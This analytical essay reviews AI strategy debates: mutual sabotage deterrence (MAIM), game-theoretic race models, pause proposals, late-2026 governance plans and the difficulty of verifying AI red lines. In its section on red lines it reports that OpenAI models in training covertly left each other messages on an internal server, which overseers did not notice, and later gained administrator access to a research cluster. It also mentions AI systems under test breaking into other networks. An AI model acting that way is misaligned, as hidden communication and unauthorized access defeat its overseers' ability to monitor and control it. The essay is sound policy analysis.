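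The advice against hardening AI projects is more difficult to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja object only to protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney says that anyone who favors MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest of five widely used security levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain that a laboratory at this level could defend itself against top-priority operations by well-resourced states, and that most AI companies were then at level two or three. Delaney reasons that weaker security would let rivals see more of each other's projects and keep cyberattacks effective, making them less likely to resort to physical strikes.

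However, if security is poor enough for a rival to enter a laboratory's network and spoil a training run, the rival can probably steal the finished model too, and so might criminals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so their strategy would require a laboratory to keep out everyone except the intelligence services of hostile great powers, which nobody has shown how to do.

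Inspection would be less dangerous than sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, which could show that a project was harmless before anyone attacked it. They expect governments to accept inspection only under pressure, and think the threat of sabotage would provide it. The simpler forms of MAIM need no treaty, but Delaney thinks that whether the arrangement could last for years would depend on verification. Without it, each side would have a reason to restart work in secret before the other did.

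Contrary to the advice against hardening, some American experts recommend it. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that no preemptive strike could disable it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for credible American commitments to answer attacks on AI infrastructure with measures such as economic sanctions. If Washington took this advice, sabotage would be harder for China and more likely to bring retaliation, and MAIM would restrain the United States less.

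### Preemption without a second strike

Hendrycks and Khoja were partly answering *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 article by Peter Wildeford and Delaney. It argued that MAIM would fail where MAD succeeds, for example because retaliation would be less reliable and attackers harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD is the wrong standard because MAIM does not involve retaliation. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project when it sees an imminent threat to its survival, without waiting for an attack. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

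If they are right, a state can take part in MAIM without a second-strike capability that would survive an attack by a superintelligence, because it acts while the rival's project is unfinished. But it has to act in time. Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could prevent the strike. Under MAD, a submarine commander can retaliate hours or days after an attack, whereas a government practicing MAIM has to decide before the project succeeds, on whatever evidence it has.

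MAIM also does not need attribution in the usual sense. Sabotage delays a project whoever carries it out, and the prospect of delay can discourage a government even if it would never identify the saboteur. The sabotaging state still needs good intelligence about its rival to know which project is dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if diplomacy fails to make a red line clear, early and limited sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed one. But a government that mistakes the attack for a hardware fault will not learn this, and one that cannot identify the attacker will not know whom to negotiate with. Anonymous sabotage can still delay a project, but to use it as a warning, the attacker has to give up some anonymity.

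Mazarr thinks the switch to preemption undermines the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In his view, MAD kept the peace because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat of one permanent. Both descriptions are accurate, but governments should protect their data centers if stability comes from making first strikes impossible, and leave them exposed if it comes from making a bid for dominance impossible.

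"Preemption" is also a loaded term. Strategists usually reserve it for striking an opponent who is about to attack, and use "prevention" for striking one who may become too strong later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote of "preventive sabotage", and Mazarr calls MAIM a threat of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, say that other states can consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. This argument is easier to accept for a project openly aimed at military supremacy than for a company automating its research to sell better software, though a rival might find the two equally dangerous.

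### Why stopping may cost as much as being stopped

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had already criticized MAIM in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage*, which called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." As Mazarr restates their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, and each would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start one.

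Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself, because governments that feared a sudden breakthrough would be tempted to strike early even if nobody had heard of MAIM. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rejecting the doctrine would remove the temptation. But they recommend MAIM as well as predict it, and a government that followed their advice would announce its threat, prepare the means to carry it out and leave its own projects exposed to sabotage. Each of those choices could make a crisis more or less dangerous.

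The commentary's most important objection is that the threat gives a rival little reason to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr wrote that halting AI development would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack," because the rival loses its program either way. The rival might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Extending the earlier arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state's AI program is worth 50 and a successful race to superintelligence would add 150. If rivals stop the race by sabotage, the state loses the program. If it instead gives up only automated AI research and continues with slower methods, it keeps the program and gains 10. The last column gives the chance of successful sabotage above which racing is the worse choice.

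| What the threat demands | What the racing state loses if rivals stop it | Chance of sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all advanced AI work | Its program (50) | 100% |
| Stop all advanced AI work | Its program and other assets worth 50 | 80% |
| Give up automated AI research | Its program (50) | 70% |
| Give up automated AI research | Its program and other assets worth 50 | 56% |
| Give up automated AI research, with a 30% chance of sabotage anyway | Its program (50) | 79% |

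The objection is correct for the demand in the first row. A state that stops is certain to lose 50, while one that races loses at most 50 and might win 150, so it should race unless sabotage is certain. The threat becomes effective if sabotage would make the state lose more than the program, as in the second row. The extra loss could come from data centers that also serve ordinary businesses, or from a counter-value threat on the top rung of the ladder.

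Hendrycks and Khoja's reply fits the third row. They think MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. If states threaten sabotage mainly against especially risky methods, such as automated AI research, a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. It can comply without giving up its program, so complying no longer sets it back as much as sabotage would. This seems to answer the objection, but only for limited demands. A government that wanted its rival to abandon advanced AI entirely would still face the problem that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe.

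The last row shows why restraint by the saboteur matters. If a state that complies still faces a 30 percent chance of sabotage, slower development is worth less to it, and the threat has to be almost as reliable as one that demands a complete halt and puts other assets at risk. As Schelling argued, a threat needs a matching promise, in this case that projects that comply will be left alone. A government that attacks harmless projects by mistake weakens its threat against dangerous ones, because rivals have less to gain by complying.

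Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it hardened the project anyway and refused to negotiate, they think other states would have ample proof of its belligerence. The extra spending is plausible, but the proof would be weaker than they suggest, because a cautious government might also harden its project. Mazarr recommends hardening as a way to prevent war.

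### How likely MAIM is to work

Delaney offers a rare numerical estimate. He uses the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but says the roles could be reversed. He adds that Russia may have even more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. He divides the prediction into three premises and gives a probability for each.

He estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. China has strong reasons to watch American AI closely and probably has the spies to do it. However, its experts may doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, and even with good intelligence about a project, they would not know what the technology will do. If progress is very fast, China may notice too late, and if it is slow, the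 United States may never get far enough ahead to be a threat.

If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He thinks China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty, because few promises Washington made beforehand could bind it once it dominated the world. One possible exception is building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But China might hold back because it fears escalation or expects to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity." However, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban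 missile crisis, if it could see that the other side's AI was improving explosively.

Finally, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The American public cares more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to slow its own AI work in exchange. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, refuse to look weak, or move development into protected sites.

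Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. This is valid because Delaney states each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. The premises therefore do not have to be independent, though he calls them "largely independent." He also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. The calculation still holds as long as the 60 percent for a Chinese attack already takes this into account.

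Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but this conflicts with his own definition of China acting. He counts China as having acted only if its attacks cause a delay of that length, so the chance of the delay is already 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, whether or not the United States backs down. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then backs down.

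The 25 percent estimate leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want. Delaney recognizes that the United States might decide not to race at all because it expects China to attack and expects to back down. Deterrence would have worked perfectly, but the case would not count toward the estimate because no attack took place. The true chance that MAIM restrains the United States could therefore be higher. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes. Lowering each probability by ten percentage points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten gives 39 percent.

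Even a reliable estimate would not show whether governments should want MAIM. Delaney compares a negotiated slowdown with an American race that China does not resist, and with a war that turns nuclear. The slowdown would allow more time to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment), but the United States would have to share influence over the future with China.

Suppose an American values a good future under American dominance at 100 and a good shared future at 90, and counts both nuclear war and failed alignment as zero. If alignment has a 50 percent chance of success in a race and 70 percent after a slowdown, the race is worth 50 and the slowdown 63. MAIM is then the better choice if its chance of ending in nuclear war is below about 21 percent. If the extra time did not improve the chance of alignment, the slowdown would be worth only 45, and this person should reject MAIM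 even if it carried no risk of war.

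## The case against relying on threats

Threats of retaliation and sabotage both depend on a government holding back if a bid for dominance looks dangerous enough. Some writers doubt that it will, because in a race to advanced AI each side may gain so much by moving first that it goes ahead despite the danger. Others argue that governments should agree on limits instead of threatening each other. If a race is hard to stop once it begins, governments have more reason to agree early.

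### The Suicide Region model

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal version of the argument about moving first, which he originally circulated in December 2025. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Tan means AI that can perform every human cognitive task at superhuman speed. The country that deploys it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost, I. With probability π, its AI works as intended and creates a prize worth V, of which the follower receives a share, s. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. The expected payoffs are:

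- Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

A country suffers the same damage, D, from the catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so D doesn't affect a government's choice between the two. Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which makes s about zero. Leading is then better whenever πV is greater than I, whether D is a recession or the end of civilization.

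Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits survives, so its payoff is about zero. A first strike is therefore worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the loss from nuclear war and I is the loss from acting itself. The table uses I = 1 and D = 100.

| Chance of success (π) | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to justify deploying AI first |
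|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |

If a first strike has only a 10 percent chance of disarming the rival, the prize has to be worth more than nine times what the state would lose in the war. This is why second-strike capability deters so well. An AI project with the same chance of success needs a much smaller prize, worth only ten times the project's cost, because a state whose project fails loses only the money it spent.

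Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of working and the prize is worth 50. The expected value of leading is then −26, and that of following is −50. Each government prefers to lead, even though both would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get zero. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 2 to 102. If D, the damage from a catastrophe, were 1,000 instead of 100, the region would run from 2 to 1,002, so a worse catastrophe would enlarge it without making either government more cautious.

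The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a version of the argument for general readers. It urges governments to abandon "the comforting delusion that deterrence will save us," particularly the hope that more chips and bigger models will create stability.

### Why waiting does not help in the model

Tan's nuclear standoff and his AI race differ in what happens if a country waits. In the standoff, waiting keeps the peace, but in the race, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. Shared catastrophe doesn't explain the difference, because nuclear war would be one too. A government that was certain its rival was about to launch nuclear missiles would have much the same reason to fire first as a country in the AI race has to deploy first.

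Tan defends the assumption by saying the race is already under way, so each country should take its rival's acceleration for granted. He contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, in which countries choose before a race begins. The RAND researchers found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

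The harm from a catastrophe also cancels out only if both countries' systems are equally risky. In Tan's example, a government gives its own AI a 90 percent chance of working and its rival's 80 percent, so it believes that leading lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That justifies deploying first even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race and might speed it up, because more frightened governments would be more anxious to deploy before a careless rival does.

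The same formula can also weaken the case for deploying first. Suppose a government thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance and its rival's would have a 60 percent chance, perhaps because the rival plans another year of testing. The prize needed to justify deploying first rises from 2 to 22, and a worse catastrophe would raise it further. Few governments rate a rival's system above their own, but inspections might persuade them to.

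Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated their AI work in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning of disaster. This fits the model, but it could also have happened because governments didn't believe the warnings. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

### If the loser can still retaliate

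Tan assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely and that the loser has no credible second strike. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, a nuclear-armed loser would keep its territory and its government. One way to represent this is to give the loser a larger share of the prize, as the next table does for an AI with a 90 percent chance of working and the same I and D as before.

| Loser's share of the prize | Prize at which leading beats following | Prize at which deploying is worth the danger |
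|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 12 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 16 |
| 45% | 11 | 22 |
| 48% | 28 | 24 |

The suicide region disappears only when the loser gets nearly half the profits from AI. Tan therefore suggests windfall clauses, treaty terms that would make the winner share its gains. A nuclear arsenal can protect a country's borders, but it probably can't force a rival to hand over that large a share. If retaliation only saves the loser from conquest, most of Tan's result still holds.

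But retaliation can also harm the leader alone, and that harm does not cancel out. Tan considers a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AI without independent safety certification. He calculates that the deposit would have to be 2D, or 200 in this example, to delay deployment until the expected benefits to both countries outweighed the dangers to both. He admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage from global ruin. However, in his equation the developer loses the deposit only if the AI fails, whereas in his text it loses the deposit for deploying without a certificate, whatever happens next. Under the rule in his text, a deposit of 20 would be enough.

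A rival's threat could have the same effect as the deposit. If deploying first reliably brought a punishment worth 20, the prize needed to justify deploying first would rise from about 1 to 23. The model is therefore an argument against relying on threats only if the winner could block or absorb the punishment, which depends on whether the rival's nuclear forces would survive. But a threat of nuclear retaliation would be less credible than a deposit, because retaliating would also devastate the country that did it.

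In Tan's model, countries can only deploy or wait, so the model doesn't test MAIM directly. Sabotage would give the country that waits a way to stop its rival. But sabotage is less permanent than the destruction of a city, because the project can start again, and a government that expects an almost unlimited prize may put up with repeated delays. Unlike a nuclear first strike, which has no comparable benefit for its victim, a rival's superintelligence could also bring new medicines and cheap energy to everyone, so a government might be unsure whether it wanted to sabotage the project at all.

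### When a pause serves both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan. In its model, each of two countries either races, accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1, and the important quantity is the harm from losing control of the AI relative to that win. The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to evenly matched countries.

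| Situation | Cost of lost control at which a country pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If both governments estimate the cost to be below the figure in the middle column, they race. If both estimate it to be above the figure in the right column, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the two figures, each does what it expects the other to do, so they need assurance more than threats. A pause is easier to reach if the loser of a race would keep something, and even a modest share has a clear effect here.

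An uneven race is harder to stop. If one country would win 80 percent of the time, it should join a mutual pause even if it thinks losing control would do very little harm. Its rival should join only if the harm is at least 3.1, because continuing while the leader pauses is its best chance to catch up.

Danger matters in this model because a country can reduce it by pausing. Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but in their equations one country still eventually builds a superintelligence and wins. If that country has paused, its superintelligence is perfectly safe and nobody suffers a catastrophe. This is the model's most optimistic assumption. A pause would be much less attractive if the extra time made the superintelligence only a little safer.

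Rendall and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing. Among other evidence, they cite an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans took a similar view. This is better evidence of what the public thinks than of what the governments that would have to agree think. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

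Much therefore depends on whether a race has begun. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* that it had not, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were releasing many advanced models for anyone to download. In October 2026, they and Matthew Rendall still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Tan's model is a warning about what could follow if the United States starts racing.

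### The case for agreed limits

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by revising a table of payoffs step by step. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for the country concerned.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing also increases catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
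| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. The second row gives a mutual race a lower value because AI that escapes human control is only one of the dangers. The winner might misuse its AI, a frightened rival might start a preventive war, or people might gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do what their owners ask. Some of these problems need laws and political agreements, not just better engineering, and a race would not leave enough time to put them in place.

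The third row reflects doubts about whether leading in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. A country with much better AI might, but one that was only slightly ahead might not, and rivals could stay close by stealing its models. Very rapid progress might open a larger gap, but if the leader lost control of its AI, no country would be dominant.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row, but this is only barely true. Racing there is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Their case therefore depends on the last row, where cooperation becomes more valuable. If the numbers in that row are taken literally, holding back is the better choice when the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, so the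 exact threshold means little, but a government still needs some confidence that its rival will hold back before cooperation makes sense.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see several ways in which a regime like MAIM could lead to war. Developers may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software, which could leave rivals able to threaten only missile strikes. A government might also wrongly believe that its rival was training a dangerous system in a particular data center and fire on it. And MAIM can restrain only leaders who already believe in it, while there may always be someone, in a phrase they borrow from nuclear history, "who doesn't get the word."

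Even a stable deterrence regime probably wouldn't last. Better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous project needed, until its developers could do without large data centers. Rivals would also want AI that was good at defeating human opponents, and AI built for that purpose might be more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that countries would train AI to favor their own interests anyway.

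Critics of relying on threats do not reject deterrence, because an AI race would also increase the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say whether racing or deterrence would increase it more. Deterrence might give states time to negotiate, or it might create so much hostility that they could not negotiate at all. The critics are more confident about cooperation because limited inspections and penalties that both sides had accepted should not make war more likely. Rivals could start with joint safety research, shared testing standards and measures against misuse, and agree on limits to AI capabilities later.

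### Proposals in late 2026

Britain has the most prominent plan. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on November 30, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would have four guardrails:

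- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

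The compact is much milder than a moratorium. Its guardrails don't forbid automated AI research, limit computing power, or penalize countries that ignore them. They might still make a later agreement easier, because governments that had already exchanged incident reports and accepted outside checks would know more about each other's projects.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain also has no dedicated AI law to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that this is because Britain wants international agreement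 first.

The G20's recent record suggests that the American reservations matter most. At its November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, which Trump boycotted, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI. The Deccan Herald noted that this went against Washington's rejection of centralized international control. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September 2026 all the members, including China and Russia, backed an American approach that favors existing regulators over new ones. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) is voluntary and encourages countries to share advice on adopting AI and training workers. The great powers can therefore sign the same document about AI, but this one requires no concessions from them.

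Companies have moved faster than governments. LaCasse reported on December 4, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development. The pledges don't bind any state, and the companies LaCasse names are all American, so the pledges would do little to reassure Washington about a Chinese project.

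Arms-control groups have concentrated on nuclear weapons. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls for the major nuclear powers to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to keeping humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Under his proposals, countries would move away from plans for prompt retaliation, giving leaders more time to check information from AI systems.

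Governments can accept these limits more easily than a halt to AI development, because none has to give up a profitable industry and few want a machine to start a nuclear war. Yet Kimball reports that the nuclear powers have not held sustained discussions even on how to put human control into practice. He also wants them to make the "sole purpose" declaration that the Biden administration hoped to reach. That declaration conflicts directly with the case for threatening nuclear retaliation against non-nuclear attacks.

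### Whether an agreement needs a threat behind it

Supporters of deterrence can reply that states are free to ignore a limit nobody enforces. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept inspections only under the threat of sabotage. Tan, who has little faith in deterrence, also thinks voluntary pauses will fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Some supporters of a ban agree that it needs force of some kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft, combines inspections with controls on the spread of the technology. Inspections can reveal a secret project but cannot stop a country that breaks the rules openly, so the draft also provides for a coalition of members to enforce them.

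This reply is largely right about cheating. In the payoff table's first row, a penalty of 2 for racing while the other side held back would end the prisoner's dilemma. Holding back, which is never the better choice without a penalty, would then be better if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back too.

But accepting penalties for cheating is different from relying on unilateral threats. In an agreement, both sides settle in advance what counts as a violation, who checks for violations and what the penalties are. In the earlier inequality, this makes a violation easier to detect and a compliant country less likely to be punished by mistake. It also lowers R, what a country loses by holding back, because its rival has accepted the same limit. A smaller penalty can then be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, though they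 admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to restrain a great power.

The threat of sabotage may also exist whether or not anyone relies on it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted this, though they deny in *Superintelligence Strategy* that they are advocating attacks on AI facilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work. Inspections would help each side do so, so an agreement that included them could make existing threats less dangerous even if it did not replace them.

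*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make violations much harder for inspectors to find. Tan adds that even reliable inspections could backfire near the end of a race. While both countries were far from success, inspections could show each that it had time to work on safety. But a country that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system rather than lose.

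A threat of punishment might not stop a government that already expects to lose everything, but a believable promise to share the benefits with it might. Tan therefore wants to pair inspections with benefit-sharing. The draft agreement is more gradual, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding enforceable limits later, as past arms control often did. Britain's four guardrails would fit the agreement's early stages, but they include no penalty for cheating and no share of the benefits for the country that comes second.

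## Can states see a violation and tell who is responsible?

Penalties and threats both require a government to know when a rival has broken a rule. With a forbidden AI project, outsiders rarely doubt who owns the data center, but they may not know what its computers are doing. After an attack, the victim may see the damage without knowing who caused it. An attack can also happen without anyone ordering it, as in 2026, when AI systems under test broke into other organizations' networks.

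### Why full automation makes a poor red line

According to MIRI, a red line has to be clear, possible to monitor, and impossible for a rival to avoid crossing if it takes the unwanted action. An invasion of Taiwan meets these conditions fairly well, because everyone knows what an invasion is, other governments would notice the attack, and China could not seize the island by force without attacking it.

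Supporters of MAIM would draw the line at fully automated AI research, not the AI-assisted research that companies already do. But AI speeds up research gradually. MIRI warns that a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic called salami slicing.

A laboratory could keep a few people involved in its research and get most of the benefit of automation without ever crossing a line drawn at full automation. Suppose AI systems do their share of a project almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. If people do half the work, the project goes twice as fast. If they do 10 percent, it goes ten times as fast, and if they do 2 percent, it goes fifty times as fast, so a decade's research takes about ten weeks. Real gains would be smaller because experiments still need time on computers.

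A lower threshold, such as 90 percent, would be hard to measure even from inside the laboratory. If AI writes nearly all the code and people choose which experiments to run, the company could honestly report that AI does almost all of the research, or that it does little of the part that matters. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this from stolen documents and intercepted messages.

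Governments could instead forbid models capable of automating research, whether or not anyone uses them that way. MIRI doubts that this would work either. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and the ban would cover ordinary commercial products. Developers also cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. Even after its main training, a model can become much more capable through further training, or through software that lets it use tools and work for longer by itself, so a model that passed inspection could later violate the ban.

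Developers can also overlook what their models have already done. In May 2026, OpenAI models in training began leaving each other messages on an internal server meant for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on the server in July did not know about it. A foreign government would normally see much less than the company's staff. But the same models later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which suggests that a skilled intelligence service might also be able to get in.

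### False alarms and missed projects

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM relies too much on things that are easy to count. He agrees that states should watch each other's chips, data centers and computing power. But progress may come from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data, none of which shows up in a satellite photograph. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which cost much less to develop than comparable American models. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. They found out because DeepSeek published the model, which a project with military aims would not do.

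The opposite mistake is to see a threat that does not exist. In Arnold's example, the United States learns that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States responds with sabotage, China may retaliate for an attack that made no sense to it.

Mistakes like this could be common even with good intelligence. As an invented example, suppose a state watches 100 large AI projects in a rival country, one of which is dangerous. Its analysts have a 90 percent chance of recognizing the dangerous project and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm over each harmless one. They should then expect about five false alarms, and any particular alarm has only about a 15 percent chance of being real. If they cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent and are still as likely to recognize the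 dangerous project, that chance rises to 48 percent. If they reach 1 percent only by being more cautious about raising alarms, and so recognize the dangerous project just half the time, the chance rises to 34 percent.

A government might still act on the 15 percent chance of a real threat, because the more it fears superintelligence, the less evidence it needs to attack. If it thinks that missing a real bid for dominance would be nine times as bad as sabotaging a harmless project, and that sabotage would work, it should attack whenever the chance of a real threat is above 10 percent. About 85 percent of the attacks it made at 15 percent would hit harmless projects.

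Arnold describes how this could get worse if each side expects the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself. Even if they are right, MAIM can improve matters only if it gives governments better information than they would otherwise have.

States would also need the information in time to respond. David Abecassis has argued that automated AI research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are months or years. About ten weeks passed between the first message on OpenAI's server and the investigation that uncovered what the models were doing. A similar delay would leave plenty of time to respond to a project that took a year, but a three-week project would be over before states learned of it.

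Arnold thinks China could monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States could monitor Chinese ones, because Western laboratories have poor security and open societies give spies more freedom. American analysts can study the many models that Chinese companies publish, but they would find it harder to penetrate the companies themselves, which have close ties to the state. If Arnold is right, China could threaten sabotage more precisely, and the United States would be more likely to hit the wrong project.

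Spying could also provoke the hostility it is supposed to prevent. An agent who copies a laboratory's plans to measure its progress can also use them to help a laboratory at home catch up, and the victim cannot tell which purpose the agent had. Arnold expects governments to respond with secrecy and disinformation that understates their progress. Companies seeking investment have an incentive to overstate theirs, so a foreign analyst may have to choose between conflicting accounts from a government and a company.

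### Vague threats and the inspection problem

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. Besides the vague American threats over cyberattacks, they cite laws, which use words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. They agree that some thresholds, such as "AGI" alone, would be too vague to be useful. But a precise line has a disadvantage, because a rival then knows exactly how far it can safely go. A cautious government may keep well away from a vague one.

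But a vague line is most useful when everyone will recognize the event, such as a national blackout, and only the response is uncertain. With AI research, the state making the threat may not know whether anything alarming has happened, and its rival may not know that it has alarmed anyone. Courts can apply vague words like "reasonable" because a judge hears both sides and examines the evidence before imposing a penalty. A government considering sabotage would be the only judge of its rival's conduct, and would rely mostly on secret evidence.

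Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage would lead rivals to accept talks and inspections, which would make the line clearer over time. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to get them by threatening to act when the rival crosses it.

MIRI's workaround is to threaten something else, such as the rival's harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival admits inspectors. That would be compellence backed by a counter-value threat. MIRI thinks that such a threat would be unprecedented, that states would resist it as blackmail, and that anyone who obtained inspections this way would have to examine them very carefully before trusting them.

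A state could also treat refusing inspections as a violation in itself, since refusal is easy to observe. But governments have innocent reasons to refuse, including protecting military and commercial secrets. In 2003 the United States cited Iraq's failure to cooperate fully with weapons inspectors as a reason to invade, and then found no active program to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

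### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI would rather move the red line to an earlier stage that outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of computing power in data centers. A chip factory is much harder to hide than a change in how researchers work. Observers would also need to guess less about intentions. In Arnold's example, the United States would not have to work out why China was building a huge computing facility, because building it would break the rule.

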